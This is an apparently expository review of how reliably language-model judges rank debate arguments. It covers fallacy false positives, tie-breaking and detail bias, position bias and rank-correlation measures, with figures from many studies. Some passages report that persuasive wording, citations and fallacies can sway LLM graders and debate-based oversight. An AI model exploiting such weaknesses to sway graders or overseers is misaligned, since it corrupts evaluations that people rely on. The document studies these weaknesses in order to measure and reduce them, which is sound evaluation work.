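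Many fallacies are faulty versions of legitimate reasoning. The philosopher Douglas Walton described common patterns of everyday inference, called argumentation schemes, and gave each a set of critical questions for judging whether an argument of that kind is good. For an appeal to authority, the questions are whether the person cited is a real expert, in the relevant field, and speaking within their competence. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, give the example of a climate argument that cites a climatologist. The same argument citing a talk-show host would be fallacious, but the wording could be almost identical, so a judge needs information about the people cited to tell the two apart.

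Appeals to consequences can also be sound or fallacious. "Big platforms can't be harming children, because that would be too awful" is a fallacy, because a claim can be both awful and true. "A break-up would fragment shared standards, so we should not do it" is a normal policy argument. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition task, distinguishes practical arguments, about whether an action is desirable, from epistemic ones, about whether a judgement is acceptable. Consequences are a good reason for or against an action. Most debate motions propose an action, so a judge that marked arguments down for predicting chains of events would penalise much of the debate, including the "strong mechanisms" it is supposed to reward under the logic-engine prompt.

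An appeal to emotion can point to something that matters. In a debate on deportation, "Think of the poor families being torn apart!" points to a real harm of the policy, though it doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefits. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), annotators disagreed about this sentence, which could count as a legitimate moral appeal or a fallacious appeal to pity. The sentence would gain points under a rubric that rewards emotional appeal.

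The two annotators in that study gave the same label to 88% of 60 arguments, even though Singh had chosen arguments with clear labels. They also disagreed about "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist." This is a false dilemma if it overlooks agnostics, but true by definition if an atheist is anyone who doesn't believe in God. Informal arguments leave premises like this definition unstated, and a charitable reader will often supply one that makes the argument work.

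Longer lists of fallacies leave more room for disagreement. Ramponi and Tonelli's two experts discussed their labels over five rounds to remove careless errors, and the researchers kept the remaining differences as equally valid readings. In a post about an American study of a fast-spreading mutation, both experts marked an appeal to authority and vagueness, but only one marked a hasty generalisation. The best competing system reached an F1 of 0.56, averaged over the two experts' labels. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score is unavoidable, because one set of labels can't match both experts where they disagree.

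### How often models flag sound arguments

When most arguments in a debate are competent, false positives (sound arguments that the judge flags as fallacious) can do more harm than missed fallacies. Singh and colleagues tested for false positives using CoCoLoFa, a collection of news comments labelled with eight types of fallacy or as non-fallacious. For each of several hundred fallacious comments, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sound argument with the same scheme and conclusion. Another model filtered out unsuitable arguments, and human annotators judged 67 of a sample of 72 to be sound. Three language models then had to name the fallacy in each argument or answer "none", without reasoning first.

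| Model | Non-fallacious comments flagged | Sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The fallacies the models named suggest a cause, which is that the models recognise an argument's scheme better than they judge whether the argument uses it correctly. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini write sound arguments on the same topics with a different scheme. Sonnet 5 named the original comment's fallacy 31 percentage points more often when the sound argument shared that comment's scheme than when it used a different one.

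These rates partly reflect how Gemini writes, so they don't predict the rate in a real debate. They also depend on the question. When the two Claude models only had to answer yes or no to whether an argument committed a fallacy, both flagged the ordinary comments more often than the specially written arguments.

Singh, the CoCoLoFa experiment's first author, had earlier published a study in which the wording of the question strongly affected how often models mistook sound arguments for fallacies. Two Llama models assessed 150 sound and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore". When the prompt briefly defined valid arguments and fallacies and told the models to classify each argument as one or the other, the smaller model wrongly flagged 9% of the sound arguments and the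 larger one 19%. When the prompt asked "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", they wrongly flagged 54% and 74%. Both models caught at least 98% of the real fallacies under either prompt.

Singh suspects that models tend to flag assertive reasoning unless told otherwise. The yes-or-no question also mentions fallacies but doesn't describe a sound argument. The rule in the logic-engine prompt doesn't describe one either, so it may cause similar over-flagging. Nobody seems to have tested this in a ranking.

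The high detection rates probably overstate how well models detect fallacies, because Singh selected fallacies with clear errors. Touché's task, which also uses Reddit comments, is harder because its organisers chose sound arguments that resembled a particular fallacy. In the official results from Touché (2026), the best system working from text without added hints caught 78% of the fallacious arguments and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. The organisers' language-model baseline flagged 77% of each group, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart.

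One entry caught over 96% and wrongly flagged only 5%, but it used versions of the comments that the organisers had rewritten knowing the correct labels. In the example on the task's page, someone complains about two unreliable Hondas and concludes that the brand is overrated. The rewritten version adds that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs", which makes the hasty generalisation much more obvious than flaws in real debates usually are.

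Tests on older models give little reason to expect that defining the fallacies in the prompt will help. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) compared ways of asking models to name the type of fallacy. Without definitions, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 18% to 60% across five datasets. Adding definitions raised it by 2 and 7 points on two datasets and left it unchanged on the other three. *The Facts Speak for Themselves* (Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz, 2025) added ten rules from a theory of reasonable discussion to the prompt. Accuracy fell from 30% to 12% for GPT-3.5 and from 49% to 42% for GPT-4, but rose from 13% to 39% for GPT-4o. Ranking arguments doesn't require naming the fallacy, though, and current models may make better use of definitions.

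### Why most demoted arguments may be sound

Even a fairly accurate judge can demote more sound arguments than fallacious ones. Suppose 4 of 20 arguments are fallacious, and the judge flags 75% of these but also 25% of the 16 sound ones. It then demotes three fallacious arguments and four sound ones.

In general, if a share p of the arguments is fallacious, and the judge flags a share s of the fallacious arguments and a share f of the sound ones, then the share of flagged arguments that are really fallacious is

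ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In the example, this is 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%. Most of the demoted arguments would be fallacious only if f were below ps / (1 − p), which is about 19% here. The next table applies some of the measured error rates to the same 20 arguments.

| System | Fallacious arguments flagged (of 4) | Sound arguments flagged (of 16) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, "valid" or "fallacy" | 3.9 | 1.5 | 72% |
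| Best Touché system, text without hints | 3.1 | 2.7 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes or no | 3.9 | 8.6 | 31% |
| Touché baseline, text without hints | 3.1 | 12.3 | 20% |

In the competition, 82% of the best system's flags were right, because about half of the arguments were fallacious. The 54% in the table uses the same error rates but a smaller share of fallacious arguments. If only one argument in 20 were fallacious, about a fifth of the system's flags would be right. Fallacies may be closer to that rare in StructDebate, since capable models wrote its arguments in a plain analytical style.

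The instruction changes the ranking in both intended and unintended ways. The judge in the earlier example flags three fallacious and four sound arguments and moves all seven to the bottom. If the arguments started in random order, about 45 pairs change order on average. In 18 of them, a sound argument moves above a fallacious one, as the user wanted. In 24, one sound argument moves above another for no good reason. The harm would be smaller if the sound arguments the judge flagged were mainly weak ones anyway, or if it moved flagged arguments down only a little.

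The rule could also make judges disagree. If two judges each wrongly flagged four of the 16 sound arguments, and their errors were independent, they would have only one in common on average. Real judges probably share more of their errors, because the same patterns mislead them. Such errors may be one reason agreement fell under the logic-engine prompt, but that prompt changed too many things at once to tell.

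### The fallacy fallacy

A more basic objection, which would apply even to a judge that detected fallacies perfectly, is that a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. The fallacy fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. For example, "My dentist says the Earth is round, so it is round" is a poor appeal to authority, but the Earth is round. An argument can also be free of fallacies and still not be worth hearing. "Some technology firms have a billion users, so some technology firms are large" is sound but useless in a debate about breaking them up.

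Defenders of the rule can reply that it ranks arguments by their reasoning, not their conclusions, which is a good answer to the point about true conclusions. A judge can mark down the dentist argument without implying anything about the shape of the Earth. All the arguments for a motion share the same final conclusion, so a judge that ranked conclusions would have to put one whole side above the other.

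The reply addresses the problem of trivial arguments less well. Suppose a speaker looks at two small platforms that protect their users' data and concludes that small platforms generally do. The generalisation is hasty, but it raises a point that better evidence might support. A judge of logical quality could reasonably rank it below the trivial argument about large firms, but a judge looking for the arguments that contribute most to the debate should rank it higher. The fallacy rule therefore suits a prompt that asks about logic better than one that asks for the "strongest" arguments without defining strength.

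The effect of ranking fallacious arguments lower also depends on what the ranking is for. In a contest between speakers, a speaker who reasons poorly only loses some credit. On a deliberation website that shows the top ten arguments, a lower ranking may hide a true and important claim because the person who made it argued badly.

### Whether fallacies sway judges

The rule would be more valuable if judges otherwise tended to reward fallacious arguments. In LOGICOM, an early test from *How Susceptible Are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024), one model tried to change another's mind on a controversial topic. Fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical ones, and GPT-4 69% more often. But the model being tested was debating rather than judging, and the topics had no correct answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily an error.

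Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, addressed the second problem with 1,952 factual questions. A model faced fallacious arguments for a false claim, over up to three rounds, only if it had first answered the question correctly and then resisted the claim stated without argument. DeepSeek-V3 avoided switching to the wrong answer in 89% of cases, GPT-4 in 84%, and the largest Llama 3.1 model in 77%. The Llama model's rate was only 29% against equivocation, which uses one word in two senses.

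It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the fallacies. The language models that wrote the fallacious arguments also received invented facts, while the earlier screening used a false claim without supporting evidence. The invented evidence, rather than the fallacies, may have caused a model to change its answer. Separating the two effects would have required arguments with the same invented facts but no fallacy.

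*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) provides more direct evidence that rhetoric influences judges. It added persuasive language to mathematics solutions and had 14 LLM judges score them. All 14 were susceptible and frequently gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions. Persuasive language isn't always fallacious, but it shouldn't raise the score of a wrong solution.

Debate judges are harder to assess because a good judge has to be open to persuasion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about legal decisions and therefore examines the influence of legal content and rhetorical form separately. Persuading a judge is a problem only if the wrong features of the argument are responsible.

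In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues studied fallacies in debates by testing people instead of language models. The 369 participants read debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. Six language models also gave verdicts, but only to screen the material. The researchers kept a manipulated debate if it swung at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the verdicts on the final set can't show how susceptible the models are.

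Adding fallacies to one side's speeches shifted the participants' choices towards that side by an estimated 7.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so this result alone doesn't establish an effect. Four manipulations together, which also included jargon and longer speeches, produced a clearer shift of 8.6 points.

Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). This difference may not mean that a warning would help, because the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more inclined to call it biased.

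For models, the closest result is about reasoning, not warnings. When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its resistance on one set of questions rose by 7 to 13 points for most types of fallacy but fell by about 2 points for appeals to authority. Reasoning may help less with these appeals because the model cannot check whether an invented expert exists.

A user could test the rule with pairs of arguments that share a scheme, one fallacious and one sound. Singh and colleagues have published more than a thousand such sound arguments, with the fallacious originals where licences allow. The user would put each version in turn into the same list, and have the judge rank the list with and without the rule. If the rule lowers the fallacious version by six places and the sound version by only one, it works as intended. If the sound version instead drops five places, the judge is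 mostly penalising the scheme.

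## Tie-break rules and the preference for detail

A judge that has to return a complete order must break ties between arguments it finds equally strong. The rule in the logic-engine prompt breaks them in favour of nuance and detail. Without a rule, the judge breaks them in a way the user can't see, perhaps by length, position in the list or chance.

### How much disagreement ties can cause

Suppose two judges agree that twenty arguments fall into five groups of four, and that all the arguments within a group are equally strong. Each group contains six pairs, so 30 of the 190 pairs are ties. If both judges break the ties independently at random, they will put about 15 of those pairs in opposite orders. Their expected τ is then

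1 − 2 × 15/190 ≈ 0.84

even though they agree about everything that matters. With two groups of ten, 90 pairs are ties, the judges reverse about 45 of them, and the expected τ is only 0.53. In general, if a share t of the pairs are ties, the expected τ can't exceed 1 − t. The same limit applies to one judge that ranks the arguments twice and breaks ties at random each time.

A judge that scores twenty arguments from 1 to 5 produces the fewest ties when its scores divide them into five groups of four. Real scores are often less even. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges' ratings of single answers concentrate near the top of the scale. If five arguments scored 5, twelve scored 4 and three scored 3, there would be 79 ties and the limit would be 0.58.

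Ties probably explain only a small part of the disagreement that Misra and colleagues found. If judges disagreed only because they broke ties at random, about two thirds of all pairs would have to be ties to produce the average τ of 0.337. In the data that Ocampo and colleagues used, crowdworkers called only 14% to 18% of pairs ties. If 15% of the pairs in the pools were ties that the judges broke at random, τ on the remaining pairs would be 0.337/0.85, or about 0.40, which is still low. The pools may contain more ties than this, since they include near-duplicates.

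### How similar is "similar"?

Even if "similar" means similar in strength, the detail rule doesn't specify how close two arguments have to be. How often judges declare ties gives some idea of how differently they might interpret the rule. The table shows how often people and two of the models tested by Ocampo and colleagues answered "Tie" when comparing the same pairs of arguments for logical quality.

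| Judge and prompt | Ties | Equivalent among 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 14.4% | 27 |
| Llama-70B, plain prompt | 2.5% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, plain prompt | 80.6% | 153 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt with detailed criteria | 92.1% | 175 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt with three examples | 1.0% | 2 |

If these judges broke every tie with the detail rule, the rule would decide five pairs for Llama-70B and 153 for Mistral-7B. Llama-70B's ranking would hardly change, while Mistral-7B's would mostly be a ranking by detail. Three worked examples, one of them a tie, were enough to move Mistral-7B's tie rate from one extreme to the other. Mistral-7B is a small, old model, and Llama-70B was much steadier, with 0.6% to 4.2% ties under every prompt and for every quality. But a rule that affects a few pairs for one judge and most pairs for another could easily make the two disagree more.

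The rule can also be impossible to follow. Suppose arguments X, Y and Z deserve 8, 7 and 6 points for strength, and arguments within one point of each other count as similar. Z is the most detailed and X the least. Y has to go above X, and Z above Y, because each is the more detailed of two similar arguments. But X also has to go above Z because it is clearly stronger, and no order satisfies all three requirements.

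### From detail to length

Detail usually takes more words. For example, an argument might say "After a break-up, newcomers could compete on merit, so prices would fall" or "After a break-up, newcomers in search, mobile software and online retail could compete on merit, so prices would fall for households and small firms alike." The second version is twice as long. A judge that follows the tie-break rule should prefer it because it is more specific, even though it gives no further reason to believe that prices would fall.

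Some judges prefer detail even without a tie-break rule. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had 15 judges compare answers to factual questions. Every answer in a set contained the same number of statements, some of them false. About half the answers also had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated one every time. It marked down obvious filler, so it seems to have responded to the appearance of substance rather than to length.

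The preference could outweigh real differences in quality. Each set had 30 answers, five of them entirely correct. Ranking the answers by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts put only 56% of the correct ones in the top five, and Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts put 50% there. Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, placed all five correct answers in the top five, though some judged only one or two sets. Most of the seven had little or no preference for elaboration. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred the shorter versions. A strong judge may therefore reward empty detail only if its prompt includes a tie-break rule that favors detail. No published study seems to have tested such a rule on its own.

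Removing the influence of length isn't always right either. On one benchmark of summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, a correction for length made it harder to find the best ones. The judge's verdicts can't settle whether a correction is justified. In the model that Xu and colleagues use, the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their values of

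θ + cx

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if it is elaborated and 0 if not, and c is the bonus the judge gives for elaboration. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtracting 0.5 from the bonus leaves every prediction the same. The verdicts therefore fit a biased judge just as well as a fair judge and better long answers, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Showing the judge the same content in a short and a long version does help, because the quality is then equal and only the bonus can explain a preference. A user can do this with arguments by adding empty elaboration to a few of them and checking whether they rise.

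### Style at equal length

Research on judges and length began in 2023, with studies that found verbosity bias and too much attention to style and grammar. The judges in those studies are obsolete, and newer work suggests that length is only one of several features that can make an argument look stronger. (*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* also found that judges did better on some lengths of argument than others.)

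Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 opening speeches for debates and compared their scores with those of 152 speeches by human experts. All five judges rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher. Length is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers cut the generated speeches to 600 words at most, and the speeches in the original collection averaged 614. The researchers suggest that structure and style may have contributed. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote in clear paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary. When explaining its scores, one judge most often described the GPT-4.1 speeches as coherent and clear.

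The speeches may also have been better, a possibility that can't be ruled out because nobody collected human ratings of them. Favouritism towards a judge's own model family can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 agreed with the GPT judges. Having a model tidy up the transcripts without changing their arguments would show how much presentation contributed.

Signs of research can have a similar effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same substance, one of which also had source labels and other citation-like features. The judges could declare a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time. Extra length alone didn't explain this, and versions with source labels had the strongest effect. A tie-break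 in favour of detail could give the same advantage to an argument that mentions "a recent report" without saying what it found.

### When judges may declare a tie

Users can allow ties instead of setting a tie-break rule, but the number of ties depends heavily on how they ask for the judgment. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chat answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to both answers in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same pairs directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%.

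The reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, which was most of them. When GPT-5 compared the two answers in these pairs directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%, against 50% for a coin flip. A direct comparison is therefore probably a better tie-break than detail.

Yagubyan is more sceptical of forced winners. The two judges in that study picked winners even though their average scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan suggests that forced choices can amplify weak or nonexistent preferences, but Landesberg's results show that close scores alone don't establish this. Yagubyan's own data support the same point, since about three in ten questions had the same winner in all 50 shuffled runs. The judges had a steady preference on those questions that their average scores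 barely showed, although the study had no reference labels to check whether it was correct.

Some judges rarely declare ties when given the option. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-question comparisons ties and often picked a winner where people saw a tie. A user can instead present each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this with search results and found ties in 24% to 45% of pairs, more often when the passages were closer in relevance. On the remaining pairs, every judge was right more than 85% of the time.

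Prompts that encourage ties too strongly can make judges declare ties even when one answer is better. Zhao and colleagues wrote increasingly strict prompts to stop judges from rewarding citations, then tested them on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but one left out a step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the complete answer. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5% of the time and otherwise declared a tie. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

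The strictest prompt practically required ties, and the correctness prompt arguably did too, since both answers were correct, so the judges may have been following instructions. But a user who only wanted to remove a bias would also have lost distinctions that people could see. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a tie is right when two answers are equivalent, reasonable when people can't separate them either, and harmful when people see a difference.

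A tie can also mean that either order would be reasonable, which is different from equal strength. For example, a judge might have no way to weigh competition (argument A) against loneliness (argument E). Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people and models may resolve such cases differently when forced to pick one answer. In their tests on toxic comments, the usual method of choosing a judge, which ignores this difference, selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the best choice. They recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. A ranking prompt could do the same by offering "either order is defensible" as a separate answer from "equally strong".

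### Random order, a second criterion or tiers

Breaking ties at random doesn't favour any style of argument, but it makes the ranking less repeatable. *Street-Level AI* (2025) ranked households by assessment scores and shuffled the tied households ten times. Spearman's ρ between the resulting rankings stayed above 0.98. A similar test on arguments should also include Kendall's τ, because ρ gives little weight to swaps between neighbours. With five groups of four tied arguments, two random tie-breaks have an average ρ of 0.96 but an average τ of 0.84.

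Specifying a second criterion makes the choice between tied arguments deliberate. For example, a user could rank by logic and break ties by relevance. Since "similar" logic is a vague condition for a tie, the judge can score the two criteria separately, and ordinary software can sort by logic, using relevance only where the logic scores are equal. This always produces a consistent order, but a coarse logic scale gives relevance a lot of influence because more arguments tie.

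Reporting tiers avoids the false precision of a complete order and shows when a tie-break matters. If a website displays the top ten of twenty arguments and the judge sorts them into two tiers of ten, the site shows the same ten whichever tie-break it uses, even though the expected τ is only 0.53. With five tiers of four, τ is higher, but the cutoff divides the third tier, so the tie-break determines which two of its four arguments readers see. The site could instead show all twelve arguments in the top three tiers, or rotate the third tier's four arguments through the last two places. Tier boundaries can still be arbitrary, because the weakest argument in one tier may be very close to the strongest in the next.

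### Ties in Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ has several versions, which differ in how they treat ties. Let C be the number of pairs that two rankings order alike, D the number they order oppositely, and N the total number of pairs. Pairs that are ties in either ranking count towards neither C nor D. Then

τ-a = (C − D) / N

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of ties in the two rankings. Without ties, both formulas give the ordinary τ. With ties, τ-a can't reach 1, and it equals the average τ that would result from breaking all the ties independently at random. τ-b adjusts for the ties, so two identical sets of tiers score 1. (Sternlicht and colleagues use another version, τ-c, to compare five-point scores with human averages, which can take many more values.)

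The table shows both measures for twenty arguments. In the first four rows, the judges agree on the same five groups of four.

| What the judges return | τ-a | τ-b |
|---|---|---|
| Both return the five tiers | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| One returns the tiers, the other a complete order | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Both break ties at random (average) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Both put longer arguments first within each tier | 1.00 | 1.00 |
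| Both name the same winner and tie all the rest | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The last row shows why τ-b needs the number of ties beside it. A judge can score perfectly on τ-b by separating almost nothing.

Like a shared bias, a shared tie-break rule can raise agreement without improving judgment. In the table, putting longer arguments first raises τ from 0.84 to 1, although the judges' opinions of the arguments stay the same. Alphabetical order would raise it just as much. To test whether a rule does more than this, a user can let the judges declare ties without it, then compare their complete rankings with and without it. If agreement rises only on the pairs they had called ties, the rule has probably just given them a common way to order those pairs. Human verdicts on the same pairs would show whether the arguments it favours are better.

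## The order of the arguments and the format of the answer

When two arguments are close in strength, a judge's choice can depend on which one it reads first. If the arguments were written independently, no order is better than another, so any change in the ranking after a reshuffle is unintended. The order of speeches in a debate does matter, because it helps a reader see who is answering whom.

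### First or second in a pair

The swap test is the simplest way to detect position bias. The judge compares X with Y, then Y with X. If it picks the same argument both times, position didn't determine the verdict. When it picks the same slot both times, it has chosen a different argument after the swap.

Let f be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first slot in both orders, and s the share on which it picks the second slot in both. Without ties, the flip rate is f + s. Another common measure is the distance between 0.5 and the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot, which works out as

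|f − s| / 2

This second measure can miss order effects, because opposite effects cancel out. A judge that picks whichever argument comes first on 10% of pairs, and whichever comes second on another 10%, scores a perfect 0, although the order determines the winner in a fifth of the pairs.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured both for judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. On pairs of chat answers, the second measure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B across 21 judges, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. The median flip rate across 16 of the judges was 9% on the chat answers and 17% on a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on the chat answers to 25.3% on the harder benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder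 one.

Small differences between these judges probably mean little. Llama's bias on the chat answers was 0.057. By the formula, that requires a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but the same paper reports 7.7%. The two figures come from separate runs, and ties may have lowered the first slot's share of wins, which would look like a bias against that slot.

Rerunning an identical prompt doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the most position bias of the 21 judges and also the highest agreement with itself on reruns, at 0.992. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking both position bias and agreement across reruns.

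The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) reports that an early paper found GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and GPT-3.5 the second. Later results show that one judge can even change direction between tasks, so a user can't use a bias measured in one setting to correct the judge's verdicts in another. When Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini compare chat answers, the answer shown first won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. When the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second on 273 of these and whichever came first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever came second on 794 pairs and whichever came first on one, although its bias on the chat answers was only 0.041.

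The clearest figures for real arguments come from Labruna and colleagues, who used 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and a similar one had not. The researchers asked five models to pick the more persuasive reply.

| Judge | Accuracy, persuasive reply first | Accuracy, persuasive reply second | Difference |
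|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 76% | 35 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30% | 82% | 52 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32% | 81% | 49 points |
| Gemini 2 | 47% | 77% | 30 points |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

Accuracy can only change if verdicts do, so the difference in accuracy is also roughly the smallest possible share of pairs on which a model changed its verdict. For Phi-4, that minimum is nearly two thirds. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned from online discussions in which the stronger argument often comes second, as a rebuttal.

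These models are old, and the test was unusually hard. The researchers left out the original post, so the judges didn't know which view the replies were meant to change. On factual questions with a supporting passage, four of the five models' scores differed by only about two points between the orders. Judges seem to rely on position when they have little else to judge by, which would make their rankings of similarly strong arguments less reliable.

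A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges picked the correct answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change their verdict, so about a third of those verdicts were wrong. On the pairs where the verdict flipped, they were correct 47% to 51% of the time, which is expected because one of the two verdicts on such a pair is always right.

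### Labels and warnings

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI, ran its own tests of language models as judges. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that eight models together chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Changing the labels or the phrasing could move this figure by 5 to 10 percentage points. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it, so the label explains part of the effect and the position of the response probably explains the rest.

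*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, among other measures, telling the judge to ignore the order. In Padolsey's test, this instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points when the labels were "(A)" and "(B)". It had a different effect with other labels.

### Early, middle or late in a list

In a longer list, a judge might favour the first arguments, the last ones, or those in the middle. The swap test then becomes a rotation, in which every argument occupies every slot once. Five arguments need five orders:

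ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC, EABCD

The judge ranks the same five arguments in several orders, with each argument listed first once. If position had no effect, the ranks the arguments receive when listed first would average 3. If they average 2.2, being listed first improves an argument's rank by 0.8 places on average.

Rotation puts A before B in four of the five orders, so a judge that prefers whichever of two similar arguments it read first will still favour A over B. Adding the five rotations of the reversed list, EDCBA, fixes this, because every argument then comes before every other one in five of the ten orders.

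Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, rotated lists of three chat answers and asked the judge to name only the best one. GPT-4o named the same winner in both orders for 76% of pairs and in all three orders for 68% of lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent on 82% of pairs and 67% of lists, and GPT-3.5 on 70% of pairs and 34% of lists. Some decline is inevitable, because three verdicts have to agree instead of two. A judge that picked at random would be consistent on half of the pairs but only a ninth of the lists.

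Shi and colleagues also found that judges were less consistent when the answers were closer in quality, and that length made little difference. The lists in their study are much shorter than the sets of twenty or forty arguments in the experiment by Misra and colleagues, and picking a winner is easier than ranking a whole list. Little is known yet about how much shuffling forty arguments would change a current judge's ranking of them.

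### Ranking debates against a formal standard

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* is the most detailed study of how judges rank whole lists of arguments. Its standard is QuAD, the formula based on attacks and support. Every argument starts at 0.5. If its attackers end up with weights b₁, b₂ and so on, and its supporters with c₁, c₂ and so on, then

weight if attacked = 0.5 × (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…

weight if supported = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

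An argument with both attackers and supporters gets the average of the two formulas' results. In one debate, the opening claim that random breath tests deter drunk driving has one attacker with a weight of 0.75 and three supporters with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first formula gives 0.125 and the second about 0.859, so the claim ends at 0.492. An argument that nobody has answered stays at 0.5 and therefore ranks above the opening claim.

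The formula also produces many ties. Four of the eight arguments in that debate have a weight of 0.5 and two have 0.25, so 7 of the 28 pairs are ties. The models had to return a complete order without ties, so even a perfect answer could reach a τ-b of only about 0.87.

The experiment used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. They ranked the arguments in 19 short debates from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against, and in the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The prompts listed the arguments in their original order but left out the links between them. The plain prompt asked the models to rank by logical strength and by the attacks and support between arguments, and to return only the list. Other versions added one or three worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, or both. The table shows average correlations (Spearman's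 ρ) between the models' rankings and the QuAD ranking.

| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One example | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

With the plain prompt, the rankings agreed only weakly with the standard. Kendall's τ also rose, from 0.09 to 0.42 on DebatePedia and from 0.08 to 0.26 on the play.

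The worked examples improved the rankings partly by showing the models what the researchers meant by strength, as intended. The term "logical strength" doesn't describe how QuAD ranks arguments, but the examples came with their QuAD rankings.

The models did worse on longer lists. With reasoning and three examples, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the one with 33 and 0.33 for the one with 39. Three acts of one play are too few to separate the effect of length from that of content, but the models also did better on the short DebatePedia debates, which average 13 arguments.

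The researchers also divided each DebatePedia debate into quarters and measured the correlation within each one.

| Part of the debate | Plain prompt | Reasoning, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second quarter | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Third quarter | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Last quarter | 0.19 | 0.51 |

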